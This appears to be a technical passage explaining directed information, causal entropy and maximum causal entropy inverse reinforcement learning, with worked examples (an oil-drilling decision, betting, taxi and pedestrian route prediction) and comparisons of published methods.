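
These ideas come from communication theory. According to *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), Hans Marko extended Shannon's theory in the 1960s to two parties who influence each other. Marko defined free information as the uncertainty about one party's next action that remains for someone who knows the whole past of both parties. He used the term "directed transinformation" for the amount by which knowing the other party's past reduces uncertainty about that action.

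Marko applied the theory to the behaviour of two monkeys and described two patterns. In the pattern he called "dictator", one monkey had more free information than the other and more influence on the other's actions. In the "hero" pattern, the two had about equal free information, but one still influenced the other more.

James Massey gave directed information its name and its usual definition in a 1990 conference paper. He was studying communication channels with feedback, in which the sender sees what has arrived before choosing the next symbol. The standard measure of what gets through a channel is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

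$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which way the information went. For example, a line may be so noisy that the receiver gets a random 0 or 1 whatever the sender transmits. If the sender sees each symbol the receiver gets and transmits it as her next one, then after ten rounds nine of the sent symbols match earlier received ones, and the mutual information is 9 × 0.69 = 6.2 nats. But the sender has communicated nothing, and the directed information from sender to receiver is zero. Massey showed that directed information sets an upper limit on how much a channel with feedback can carry.

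Gerhard Kramer developed the theory further in his 1998 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, with Massey as examiner. Ziebart and colleagues take their definitions of causally conditioned probability and causal entropy from him, along with the double-bar notation. Other researchers had used causal entropy to study feedback channels, decentralized control, investment and data compression before Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict behaviour.

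### Directed information and its conservation law

In the notation used here, the directed information from observations to actions is

$$I(S_{1:T}\to A_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(S_{1:t};A_t\mid A_{1:t-1})=H(A_{1:T})-H(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T}).$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far help someone who already knows the earlier actions to predict the next one. In the oil example, this is the difference between the first two rows of the table, 1.36 − 1.11, or about 0.24 nats using the unrounded values. It measures how much it helps the neighbour to see the result before predicting whether the owner will drill.

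In the other direction, from actions to observations, the definition is

$$I(A_{1:T-1}\to S_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(A_{1:t-1};S_t\mid S_{1:t-1})=H(S_{1:T})-H(S_{1:T}\,\|\,A_{1:T-1}).$$

Someone who knows only the policy has 1.09 nats of uncertainty about the result, including whether there will be one. If they also know whether the owner tested, 0.41 nats remain, so the directed information from actions to results is about 0.68 nats. This equals the entropy of the decision to test, because the result always shows whether the owner tested.

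The two directed quantities add up to the mutual information between the sequences:

$$I(S_{1:T};A_{1:T})=I(S_{1:T}\to A_{1:T})+I(A_{1:T-1}\to S_{1:T}).$$

In the oil example, the sum is 0.24 + 0.68 = 0.92 nats. Subtracting the bottom row of the table from the top row gives the same mutual information directly, 1.36 − 0.44 = 0.92 nats.

The law follows from the equation that splits agent from environment. Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the joint entropy of the actions and observations is H(A‖S) + H(S‖A), with the actions in the second term delayed by one step. Mutual information is H(A) + H(S) minus this joint entropy. Grouping the action terms and the observation terms gives the two directed quantities. According to Tsur and colleagues, Marko was the first to discuss such a law. James and Peter Massey later stated it in a two-page paper, *Conservation of mutual and directed information*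 (Massey and Massey, 2005).

The law also explains why the two entropies in the table differ. The causal entropy exceeds the ordinary conditional entropy by exactly the directed information from actions to observations, here 0.68 nats. Ordinary conditioning understates the uncertainty of choices by this amount because it includes later observations, which carry information about those choices.

Directed information measures how much two sequences depend on each other under a given policy, which can differ from how much one could influence the other. If the owner always tests, the directed information from her actions to the results is zero, even though she could prevent a result by not testing.

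It also doesn't usually measure what information is worth. A result can reduce uncertainty without changing the best choice, as it does for an owner already 90% sure of oil. But in one kind of problem, it does measure that worth. Tsur and colleagues describe a gambler who bets on a series of horse races and sees side information before each. If he bets to make his wealth grow as fast as possible, the side information raises his growth rate by the directed information per race from the side information to the winners.

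Suppose each race has two equally good horses, the bookmaker pays double the stake, and a tipster is right nine times in ten. Without tips, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average in the long run. With them, he should put 90% of his money on the tipped horse and 10% on the other. His long-run growth rate is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats per race, or about 44%. This equals the amount by which the tip reduces his uncertainty about the winner, from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

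### Why one direction needs a delay

In the conservation law, S_t can help to predict A_t, but not the reverse. The delay reflects the order of events, because the owner sees S_t before she chooses A_t, so her choice to drill cannot affect that result.

Without the delay, the sum would count some of the dependence twice. The drilling decision is evidence about the test result, since an owner who drills after testing has probably seen a positive result. The directed information from actions to results would rise from 0.68 to 0.92, and the sum of the two directions would be 1.16, which is 0.24 more than the mutual information. Tsur and colleagues call this extra term instantaneous information. It measures the information shared by two variables with the same time index, given everything earlier.

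In this example, the result and the drilling decision have the same index, so all the information that flows from results to actions is instantaneous. Transfer entropy, a popular related measure, leaves out the instantaneous term, so the transfer entropy from results to actions is zero here even though the owner uses the result. Numbering the result as part of the previous step would fix the problem.

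### Another quantity called causal entropy

In all these definitions, "causal" refers only to order in time, and means that the future does not inform the present. Directed information can flow from one sequence to another even when the first does not influence the second. Tsur and colleagues discuss a sequence of fair coin tosses alongside a second sequence whose value at each step is the next toss. For example, a friend who has peeked at ten coins under ten cups might announce the next coin each time someone lifts a cup. The directed information from his announcements to the coins is 6.2 nats because each announcement makes the next coin certain, even though he has no effect on how the coins landed.

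Economists use the word "causality" in a similar way. One series "Granger-causes" a second series if the past of the first helps to predict the next value of the second, even when the second's own past is known. The friend's announcements Granger-cause the coins in this sense.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, use the name "causal entropy" for something else: the uncertainty that remains about Y after someone sets X to a value from outside. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, such an act is an intervention, written do(X = x). It cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The definition is

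$$H_c(Y\mid do(X\sim X'))=\sum_x P(X'=x)\,H(Y\mid do(X=x)).$$

Here X′ is an intervention protocol, which gives the probability of setting X to each value. The measure is meant to help find out how much control one variable has over another.

The two quantities can be at opposite extremes. Suppose two screens show the outcome of the same hidden toss of a fair coin, one just before the other. Someone who has seen the first screen can predict the second with certainty, so the causal entropy of the second given the first, as Ziebart and colleagues use the term, is zero. Now suppose an engineer forces the first screen to show heads. The second screen still shows the coin's outcome, because the first has no control over it. The interventional quantity is therefore 0.69 nats, the highest it can be.

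A hidden common cause is not the only source of disagreement, because the interventional quantity also depends on the protocol. Simoes and colleagues use a case with the structure of a machine that always prints 0 when a switch is off and prints 0 or 1 at random when it is on. The switch is normally on a tenth of the time. The entropy of the output is then 0.20 nats, and for an observer who sees the switch it falls to an average of 0.07. If an experimenter instead turns the switch on half the time, the interventional entropy is 0.35 nats, more than the original 0.20. On average, observing never increases uncertainty, but intervening can. (The proof in the paper gives the original entropy as about 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a variable with two values. The correct figure is 0.29 bits, and the conclusion holds.)

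The two meanings are still connected. Tsur and colleagues explain that if a model includes every common cause of the two sequences and lists all the variables in time order, causally conditioning on a sequence gives the same probabilities as setting it by intervention. This also explains the 0.409 probability of not testing alongside a positive result. If a dishonest surveyor puts a positive report on the owner's desk whether or not she ordered one, she will not have ordered it in 41% of cases.

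Even then the two entropies can differ, because they average over different results. Suppose the owner treats the false report like a real one and drills with probability 0.958. Her decision to test still has an entropy of 0.68 nats, and her drilling decision now always has an entropy of 0.17 nats, so the interventional entropy for this protocol is 0.85 nats. The causal entropy of her ordinary behaviour is 1.11 nats, because it also includes the occasions when she sees a negative result or none, and her drilling is harder to predict on those occasions.

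## How does maximizing causal entropy turn a diagram into a prediction of behaviour?

Causal entropy measures how hard it is to predict someone whose policy is known. A forecaster usually does not know the policy and has only some averages from past behaviour. Suppose the landowner's neighbour has learned that owners like her earn 15.07 per field on average. The best plan earns 25, and tossing a coin at every decision earns 2.5. Many policies would earn 15.07. She might always test, drill after every positive result and also drill after just under half of the negative ones, or she might make occasional mistakes in every situation.

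The principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is a rule for such cases. Among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, the forecaster should pick the one with the highest entropy, because any other would build in assumptions for which he has no evidence. Ziebart and colleagues apply the rule to choices made under gradual revelation by maximizing causal entropy instead of ordinary entropy:

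$$\max_{\pi}\;H(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{\pi}[F]=\tilde E[F],\quad\text{given } P(S_{1:T}\,\|\,A_{1:T-1}).$$

F stands for one or more features, which are quantities computed from a complete course of events, such as the number of tests or the money earned. The average on the left is what the policy would produce, and Ẽ[F] is the average in the observed behaviour. The forecaster also knows the environment's part of the causal split, which in the oil example is the probability of each test result.

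*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why matching average features is enough to match performance. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with the same average features has the same expected utility, even if nobody knows the weights. Working out the weights from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Matching alone leaves many policies and many weights possible, and maximizing causal entropy determines which policy to use.

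### From the constraint to a soft maximum

The standard way to maximize something under a constraint is to turn the constraint into a penalty. This gives the Lagrangian, which has one weight θ for each feature:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=H(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})+\theta\cdot\big(E_{\pi}[F]-\tilde E[F]\big).$$

For fixed weights, the observed average is constant, so the best policy maximizes the average of θ·F plus the surprise of each choice, −ln π. This is an ordinary decision problem with an added reward for unpredictability, and backward recursion can solve it.

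At the last decision, let Q(a) be the expected value of θ·F after option a, given everything seen and done so far. The policy there must maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[Q(a)-\ln\pi(a)\big],$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each option to zero shows that Q(a) − ln π(a) must be the same for every option. Call this common value V. Then π(a) = exp(Q(a) − V), and since the probabilities add up to 1,

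$$V=\ln\sum_a \exp Q(a).$$

V is also the value of the whole situation, because the sum being maximized is an average of terms that all equal V. Ziebart and colleagues call this expression a soft maximum. It always exceeds the largest Q(a), by at most the logarithm of the number of options, and the gap is largest when all the options are equally good.

At earlier decisions, V takes the place of the later utility, just as the table ρ did in the recursion for the best plan. Write h for the history up to a decision, s for what the decision maker learns next, and F(h, a) for the features that the choice adds. The full solution is

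$$Q(h,a)=\theta\cdot F(h,a)+\sum_s P(s\mid h,a)\,V(h,a,s),$$

$$V(h)=\ln\sum_a\exp Q(h,a),\qquad \pi(a\mid h)=\exp\big(Q(h,a)-V(h)\big).$$

For the last decision, Q is the expected θ·F, because no later decision adds to it. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary maximum gives the usual method for finding the best plan. The sums over what the decision maker observes remain ordinary averages, because she chooses her actions but not her observations.

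If the only feature is a utility U, its weight is the rationality parameter β. Dividing the equations by β keeps the values in the units of U, and the soft maximum becomes

$$V(h)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a\exp\big(\beta\,Q(h,a)\big).$$

As β grows, this approaches the ordinary maximum.

Ziebart and colleagues describe their problem as convex, meaning it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general. Both are right because they use different unknowns. In the oil example, the probability of testing and then drilling after a positive result is a product of two policy probabilities, so average earnings are not linear in the separate probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole sequences as their unknowns, and average earnings are linear in those.

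The derivation also requires that some policy can match the observed averages while giving every option a positive probability. An owner who earns 25 on average violates this condition, because only the best plan earns that much. No finite β reproduces her behaviour, although a large β comes close.

### Influence diagrams that predict

Ziebart and colleagues call the graphical version of the model a maximum causal entropy influence diagram. It has the same nodes and arrows as an ordinary influence diagram, but two kinds of node have a new role.

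| Node | Ordinary influence diagram | Maximum causal entropy influence diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Probabilities given its parents | The same |
| Decision | Its parents show what she knows; solving finds the best option | Its parents show what she knows; solving finds a probability for every option |
| Utility | A known function of its parents | A weighted sum of features of its parents, with weights that may have to be learned |

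In such a diagram, utilities act as potentials, numbers that determine the options' relative probabilities. The ratio of two options' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their Q values. An option slightly worse than the best one is therefore almost as probable, while a much worse option has a small but nonzero probability.

The recursion cannot include variables that the decision maker never sees, so the forecaster must first average them out. In the oil example, he needs the probability of each test result and the expected payoff of drilling in each situation, the same averages used to find the best plan.

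The forecaster must take these averages before he applies the exponential. For an owner who has not tested, drilling has an expected payoff of 10. With β = 0.05, its weight is exp(0.5) = 1.65, compared with 1 for not drilling, so she drills with probability 0.62. If the forecaster instead averaged the exponentials for the two states of the ground, drilling would have a weight of 0.4 × exp(5) + 0.6 × exp(−2.5) = 59.4 and a probability of 0.98. Almost all of that weight comes from the case with oil, as if the owner could count on finding it.

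### The oil example with soft values

With β = 0.05, the drilling decision has these values.

| What the owner knows | Value with the best choice | Soft value | Probability of drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 62.5 | 63.4 | 0.958 |
| Negative result | 0 | 2.7 | 0.128 |
| No test done | 10 | 19.5 | 0.622 |

After a positive result, for instance, the soft value is 20 × ln(exp(3.125) + 1) = 63.4. Testing is then worth 0.48 × 63.4 + 0.52 × 2.7 − 5 = 26.8, and not testing is worth 19.5. The difference, before rounding, is 7.35. Multiplying it by β gives 0.3675, so the probability of testing is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3675)) = 0.59.

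These are the probabilities used earlier to illustrate causal entropy. The policy earns 15.07 on average, so it fits what the neighbour knows. Its causal entropy of 1.11 nats is the highest possible for a policy with those average earnings.

The soft values include a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of later choices divided by β. Excluding the bonus, an owner who follows this policy earns 21.2 on average if she tests and 6.2 if she does not. The bonus adds 5.6 if she tests and 13.3 if she does not. It is larger without a test because her drilling decision is then much harder to predict. A forecaster who left out the bonus and assumed perfect later choices would value testing at 25 and not testing at 10, and would put the probability of testing at 0.68.

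The bonus is there because the neighbour's only evidence about how the owner behaves is her average earnings. It doesn't imply that she enjoys being unpredictable. Without a test, drilling and not drilling are close in value, so more ways of acting fit those earnings.

### Learning the weights

The neighbour knew the average earnings but not β. To find it, he can start with any weights, compute the policy, and compare the average features it produces with the observed ones:

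$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big(\tilde E[F]-E_{\theta}[F]\big),$$

where α is a small step size. If the real owner has more of some feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if she has less, it goes down. At each step the forecaster runs the soft recursion backwards to get the policy and then forwards to get its average features. The function that these steps minimize has a single lowest level, so small enough steps lead there from any start.

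The next table shows how the model changes with β.

| β | Probability of testing | Drilling after positive | Drilling after negative | Drilling without a test | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 20.5 |
| Without limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

The rule raises β when it is 0, because the model's average earnings are too low, and lowers it when it is 0.1, because they are too high. The model's average equals the owner's when β is 0.05. An owner who earned less than 2.5 on average would get a negative β, as if she were trying to lose money.

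With several features, the weights can also show what a person cares about. If the neighbour records the number of tests and the drilling profit separately, the owner in the example gets a weight of 0.05 for each unit of profit and −0.25 for each test. Dividing the second weight by the first gives −5, which matches the test's fee of 5. For an owner who makes the same drilling choices in each situation but tests 80% of the time, the weight on profit is still 0.05, but the weight on a test is 0.77. She acts as if each test were worth 15.4 to her after the fee.

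Ziebart and colleagues describe a mechanic who tests and replaces parts of a car that will not start. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement. The weights on these features could show whether he is trying to serve the owner, make money or get through a full schedule.

Gleave and Toyer show that, when utility is a weighted sum of features, the learning rule can also be justified as maximum likelihood estimation, because it moves the weights in the direction that makes the observed choices more probable. With this justification, researchers can replace the weighted sum with a more complicated function, such as a neural network. The argument from maximum entropy then no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer say that the method still seems to work well in practice.

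Different utilities can also lead to the same policy. For example, giving the owner an extra 10 whatever she does would not change her probabilities. Doubling every payoff would change them, although the best plan would stay the same. With β still at 0.05, the probability of testing would rise from 0.59 to 0.77, just as if β had doubled. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that putting a known utility into the formula without adjusting β is therefore unsafe, because the prediction would depend on the utility's units. They fit β to the behaviour instead, which removes this dependence and prepares the model for use as a measure of purpose.

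### Why the model needs perfect recall

Ziebart and colleagues require a slightly relaxed form of perfect recall. The decision maker may forget an observation if the d-separation test shows it is irrelevant to later utilities, given what she still knows. The ski shop owner can therefore forget last month's stock.

The soft recursion, like the ordinary one, relies on perfect recall. If the landowner forgets which of the two laboratories she used, the soft value of a positive result depends on how often she chooses the careful laboratory. But how often she chooses it also depends on that soft value, so the forecaster cannot compute either first.

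The problem also stops being convex and may no longer have a single answer. In an example adapted from Janzing (2021), *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, two clerks each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and a forecaster knows only that their choices always match. If the clerks choose independently, this is possible only if both always choose A or both always choose B. Both solutions have zero entropy, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either. The forecaster cannot average them either, because if each clerk independently chose A half the time, they would match only half the time.

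If the clerks match only 90% of the time, there are still two rival answers, one in which each clerk chooses A with probability 0.95 and one in which each does so with probability 0.05. If the second clerk can see the first one's choice, there is a single answer, in which the first chooses A half the time and the second makes the same choice as the first 90% of the time.

A forecaster could fit the model as if the decision maker forgot nothing. The forecaster would then predict that the pig breeder without records responds to old test results he no longer knows. Another option is to restrict the policy to what the breeder remembers and search for a good solution by trial and error, but the forecaster would lose the recursion and the assurance that the solution is the best one.

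Ziebart and colleagues face the same obstacle when several agents have unknown utilities, because the constraints multiply the agents' policies together. They update one agent's policy at a time, as single policy updating does, so the result may not be optimal.

### Weighting whole histories instead

An earlier method applies the principle of maximum entropy to complete histories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Ziebart published with three colleagues in 2008, uses one distribution over whole sequences of decisions. In its general form, the probability of a history τ is

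$$P(\tau)\propto q(\tau)\,\exp\big(\beta\,U(\tau)\big),$$

where q(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the chance events in it. If each action has only one possible outcome, this gives the same predictions as maximizing causal entropy, as Gleave and Toyer show. If chance plays a part, the two methods can disagree.

The oil example has four histories with a test and two without. Suppose the forecaster averages out the oil as before, so that only the test result is left to chance. With β = 0.05, the weights of the four histories with a test add up to

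$$e^{-0.25}\big[0.48\,(e^{3.125}+1)+0.52\,(e^{-1.923}+1)\big]=9.35.$$

The two histories without a test have a total weight of exp(0.5) + 1 = 2.65, so the probability of testing is 9.35 / 12.00 = 0.78 instead of 0.59.

When the owner tests, the same weights give a positive result a probability of 0.95, although the true probability is 0.48. The exponential raises the probability of histories with high utility, such as one in which the test is positive and she finds a good field, as if she could partly choose the test result. Average earnings in this model are 41.6, but no real policy can average more than 25.

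Ziebart and colleagues trace the error to one step in the recursion. The value of an action should be an average over what happens next. The older method takes a soft maximum there too:

$$Q(h,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_s P(s\mid h,a)\exp\big(\beta\,V(h,a,s)\big),$$

plus any immediate utility, here the test's fee. An improbable event costs the agent only a penalty of ln P(s | h, a), and a large enough payoff can outweigh it. In the oil example this makes testing worth 44.7 instead of 26.8. Ziebart and colleagues call the resulting predictor a latent conditional random field and use it as a rival to their own model.

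When the histories include the oil, the older method's predicted probability of testing falls to 0.44, because the method works as if the owner could partly choose whether the field contains oil. It gives oil a probability of 0.99, so she gains nothing from a test that costs 5. Whether the older method predicts too many tests or too few therefore depends on which chance events the forecaster includes.

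Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an agent who can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut. The goal gives a reward of 1. The shortcut leads there half the time and otherwise to a loss of 100, so the safe path always has the higher expected return. But in the older model, the penalty for reaching the goal by the shortcut is only ln 2, about 0.69. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

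Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the older formula. They agree that its extension to chance events rested on a rough argument, and they supply a rigorous one. They show that the formula gives the distribution over histories that matches the observed features and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q, the weights that come from chance alone. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They also see an advantage in treating each history as a whole, because the model learns all parts of the behaviour together.

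The derivation is sound, but it lets the probabilities of chance events in the model differ from the real ones by a limited amount. This matters when a forecaster wants a policy. Suppose he fits the older model to the owner's average earnings of 15.07. The fitted β is 0.017, and tests in the model are positive 70% of the time. Real tests are positive 48% of the time, so the owner would earn only 8.1 if she followed the fitted policy. The model matches her earnings only because it overestimates how often tests are positive. A maximum causal entropy policy earns what the real owner earns, because the environment's probabilities are fixed before fitting.

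### The smallest worst-case loss

Preferring the least committed policy may seem a matter of taste. Ziebart and colleagues give it a firmer basis with a theorem about prediction. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability for each choice just before the owner makes it, and his loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to what she actually did. This is called log-loss. The maximum causal entropy policy solves

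$$\min_{P}\;\max_{\tilde P}\;E_{\tilde P}\big[-\ln P(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})\big],$$

where P is the forecast and P̃ is the owner's true policy, which can be any policy with the observed average features. In other words, no other forecast has a smaller average loss in its worst case.

The soft recursion shows why. The loss at each decision is V − Q. When the losses are added up and averaged, the soft value after one decision cancels against the soft value before the next. Only the value at the start and the total features remain:

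$$E_{\tilde P}\big[-\ln P(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})\big]=V_{\text{start}}-\theta\cdot E_{\tilde P}[F].$$

In the oil example this loss is 1.868 − 0.05 × 15.07 = 1.11 nats, which is the causal entropy of the model. It is the same for every owner who earns 15.07, whatever her policy. For example, one such owner always tests, drills after every positive result and drills after just under half of the negative ones. The forecaster loses an average of 0.526 nats on her decision to test and 0.588 on her decision to drill, for a total of 1.11. Someone who knew her policy would lose only 0.36 nats.

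No forecast can guarantee an average loss below 1.11 nats, because the owner might be following the maximum causal entropy policy itself. If she is, every other forecast loses more than 1.11 on average. A forecaster who gives each option a probability of one half always loses 1.39, so knowing the average earnings lowers the loss the neighbour can guarantee by about 0.27 nats.

The idea that maximum entropy gives robust predictions predates maximum causal entropy. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2013) traces it to Topsøe in 1979 and to Grünwald and Dawid, whom Ziebart (2010) also credits in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Ziebart and colleagues extended Grünwald and Dawid's result to observations that arrive between choices. They note that the older method, which maximizes a different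 entropy and then averages out the future observations, does not guarantee robust predictions.

The guarantee holds only if the forecaster knows the true probabilities of the observations, uses only what has been revealed when he makes each prediction, and has the right average features. If the owner really earns 5 instead of 15.07, the forecaster's loss is 1.868 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.62 nats, which is worse than if he had given every option a probability of one half. Averages from a small sample are never exact, so Ziebart and colleagues suggest requiring only an approximate match, which amounts to penalizing large weights during fitting.

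The guarantee also applies only to log-loss, so the forecast may not give the most correct guesses. It also holds whether or not the features are useful for prediction. If the neighbour had recorded only how often owners whistle at work, his forecast would be useless, even though it would have the smallest worst-case log-loss for someone with that information.

### Janzing's objection

Janzing accepts that entropy should respect the order of cause and effect but finds the usual reason for this inadequate. He criticizes the argument in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013). As he reads the paper, the forecaster maximizes the entropy of each step in turn and ignores constraints that involve later observations because the forecaster has not seen them yet. Janzing objects that the forecaster could still use what is known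 about those observations, by taking the later constraints into account and allowing for uncertainty.

In Janzing's example, a process takes the value 1, 2 or 3 and then takes a second value. A switch determines which second values are possible, and its position becomes known after the first value but before the second. If the switch is on, 1 can lead to 2 or 3, while 2 and 3 both lead to 1. If it is off, each value can lead to any value, including itself. That makes 4 + 9 = 13 possible combinations of switch position and values. According to Janzing, maximum causal entropy gives each first value a probability of one third, since the switch's position is still unknown. Treating the 13 combinations as equally likely would give 1 a probability of 5/13, or 0.38, because starting with 1 leaves more possibilities open.

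The 2010 formulation by Ziebart and colleagues maximizes the sum of the entropies over all steps at once, so the freedom at the second step affects the choice at the first. If the switch is on half the time, the first value is 1 with probability 0.41, which is even higher than in Janzing's alternative.

The log-loss theorem also supports this choice. If the process always stays within the rules, a forecaster who uses the 0.41 loses an average of 1.78 nats over the two steps, whichever first value occurs. He can lose 1.85 if he treats the 13 combinations as equally likely, and 1.99 if he starts with one third each. However, the theorem requires a known probability for the switch. Janzing's count of 13 doesn't include one, and a forecaster who doesn't know that probability cannot use the theorem to answer Janzing.

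Janzing also raises a wider concern that is harder to answer, using the example of a ball that enters a device through one of three openings. The first opening leads to two exits, while the other two lead to a single shared exit. Most people would give each opening a probability of one third. If a forecaster maximizes the total entropy of the opening and the exit, the first opening gets one half because it has more exits. The ball then seems to choose its opening for the sake of what comes afterwards, which Janzing describes as suggesting "intentional behaviour". He would treat the cause as independent of the mechanism that produces the effect, and maximize the entropy of the cause first.

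This independence is the wrong assumption for a person making plans. The landowner orders a test because of what the result will allow her to do, so her first choice should depend on how the test works. But the model also gives higher probability to choices that leave more options open, even when nothing is at stake. If the law allowed drilling only after a test, an owner with β = 0 would test with probability two thirds, because testing leaves her two options and not testing leaves one. The theorem doesn't show that real people with no preference would do this.

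Ziebart and colleagues present their principle as suitable for any sequence in which later observations do not influence earlier variables. Applying it to a process without a purpose, like the rolling ball, requires a further argument of the kind Janzing asks for.

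## How well do these models predict behaviour?

The log-loss theorem does not show that maximum causal entropy forecasts are accurate for real people. Researchers have tested the models on simulated behaviour, where they know the true utilities, and on taxi drivers and pedestrians, whose true utilities are unknown.

### Three tests on simulated behaviour

Ziebart and colleagues included three experiments in their 2010 paper, and a computer generated the behaviour in all of them.

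In one experiment, a simulated helicopter tries to hover in place. Its cost is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the error. Ziebart and colleagues took the best controller for this cost, added random errors to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. They then inferred the cost from these flights with two methods, maximum causal entropy and the older maximum margin planning. Maximum margin planning looks for a cost under which the recorded behaviour clearly beats every alternative. No such cost exists if that behaviour contains mistakes, and the controller built from the cost this method inferred performed poorly. The controller built from the maximum causal entropy cost did better than the recorded flights.

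With quadratic costs, the fitted policy takes the best action for the inferred cost and adds random noise. On average it performs as well as the recorded flights, so in theory the same policy without the noise must do at least as well. But the test was easy for the model, because the pilot's errors were much like the noise the model assumes.

The second experiment was a game of pursuit in which three agents took turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others, and its moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. Even this small game produced some elaborate behaviour, such as one fugitive escaping by helping the pursuer corner another, whom the pursuer preferred.

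Ziebart and colleagues tried six settings of the utilities and success rates. For each, they fitted the maximum causal entropy model to five runs of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. They compared it with a latent conditional random field, which treats agents as if they could partly choose the outcomes of chance events. They measured the predictions by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions actually taken. Maximum causal entropy consistently had the lower perplexity. Of the three experiments, only this one directly compares the causal model with the older way of handling chance.

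The third experiment used the mechanic, who works on the car until it starts but cannot see which part has failed. It compared the causal model with a Markov model that predicts each action from how often he has taken it before, without regard to his reasons. The causal model predicted better even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon fell to the lowest level possible given the randomness in the mechanic's choices.

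### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The best-known test on people came two years before the causal version of the model. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) put GPS devices in the cabs of 25 taxi drivers for three months and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving. They modelled the area as a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Each segment had a penalty that depended on features such as its length, speed limit and number of lanes, and later also on the time of day and traffic reports. They fitted a single set of feature weights for all drivers to 80% of the trips and tested it on the rest.

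Drivers often take routes other than the fastest. In an earlier study of 102 drivers, only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour or after snow. In each condition, the most popular route was the favourite of at most eight students.

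The table shows how well three methods predicted the next turn and the whole route when the destination was known.

| Method | Next turn correct | Share of route distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 86.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | Not tested | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Maximum entropy with traffic and time of day | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

Random guessing predicted the next turn correctly 46.4% of the time. The model was correct 91.0% of the time without traffic and time of day, so those factors account for only part of its advantage.

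The Markov models did worse because they need past examples of each situation. One of them predicted a turn from what drivers with the same destination had done at that junction. When Ziebart and colleagues specified destinations more precisely, by dividing the map into four million cells instead of a single cell, this model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 59.3% because few past trips matched. The maximum entropy model can handle a destination no driver has visited because it adds up the costs of the roads that lead there.

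With Bayes' rule, the model can also predict a driver's destination from the route so far. After a tenth of the trip, its predictions were off by 6.7 kilometres on average, compared with 7.7 for the best version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes. After 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 4.5 kilometres against 4.7.

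These predictions came from the older method, which weights whole trajectories. The causal method would give the same predictions, because a turn at a junction always leads to the same road on the map. The taxi results support the idea that drivers roughly minimize a cost function, but they don't favour the causal method over the older one. They also don't test how drivers respond to surprises, because the model treats traffic as known when it computes a route.

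### Pedestrians and daily routines

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the same idea to people walking. Their model assumes that a person heads efficiently for some destination, and it learns from features of the surroundings how strongly people avoid passing through a place. It can therefore still make predictions when the furniture has moved or the building is different. A robot can use these predictions to plan a short path that doesn't get in people's way. Ziebart and colleagues report a measurable improvement from this approach. This study also came before the causal version. In his thesis, Ziebart later presented the taxi data and several weeks of indoor walking data as applications of maximum causal entropy, which is legitimate as long as each move in the model has only one possible outcome.

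A third test on people was less impressive. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used diaries from 12,248 participants in the American Time Use Survey to predict a person's daily activities, sorted into 18 broad classes. They measured how many bits it took to encode a day's activities, where fewer bits mean a better forecast. A simple Markov model needed 122.6 bits and theirs needed 118.3, about 3.5% fewer. But their model also used the person's age and sex and the time of day, so the whole improvement might come from this extra information rather than from treating people as purposeful.

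The gain may be small partly because such models handle durations badly. If the chance of stopping an activity is the same at every moment, the most probable duration is the shortest one. But people who usually brush their teeth for about 90 seconds rarely stop after five seconds.

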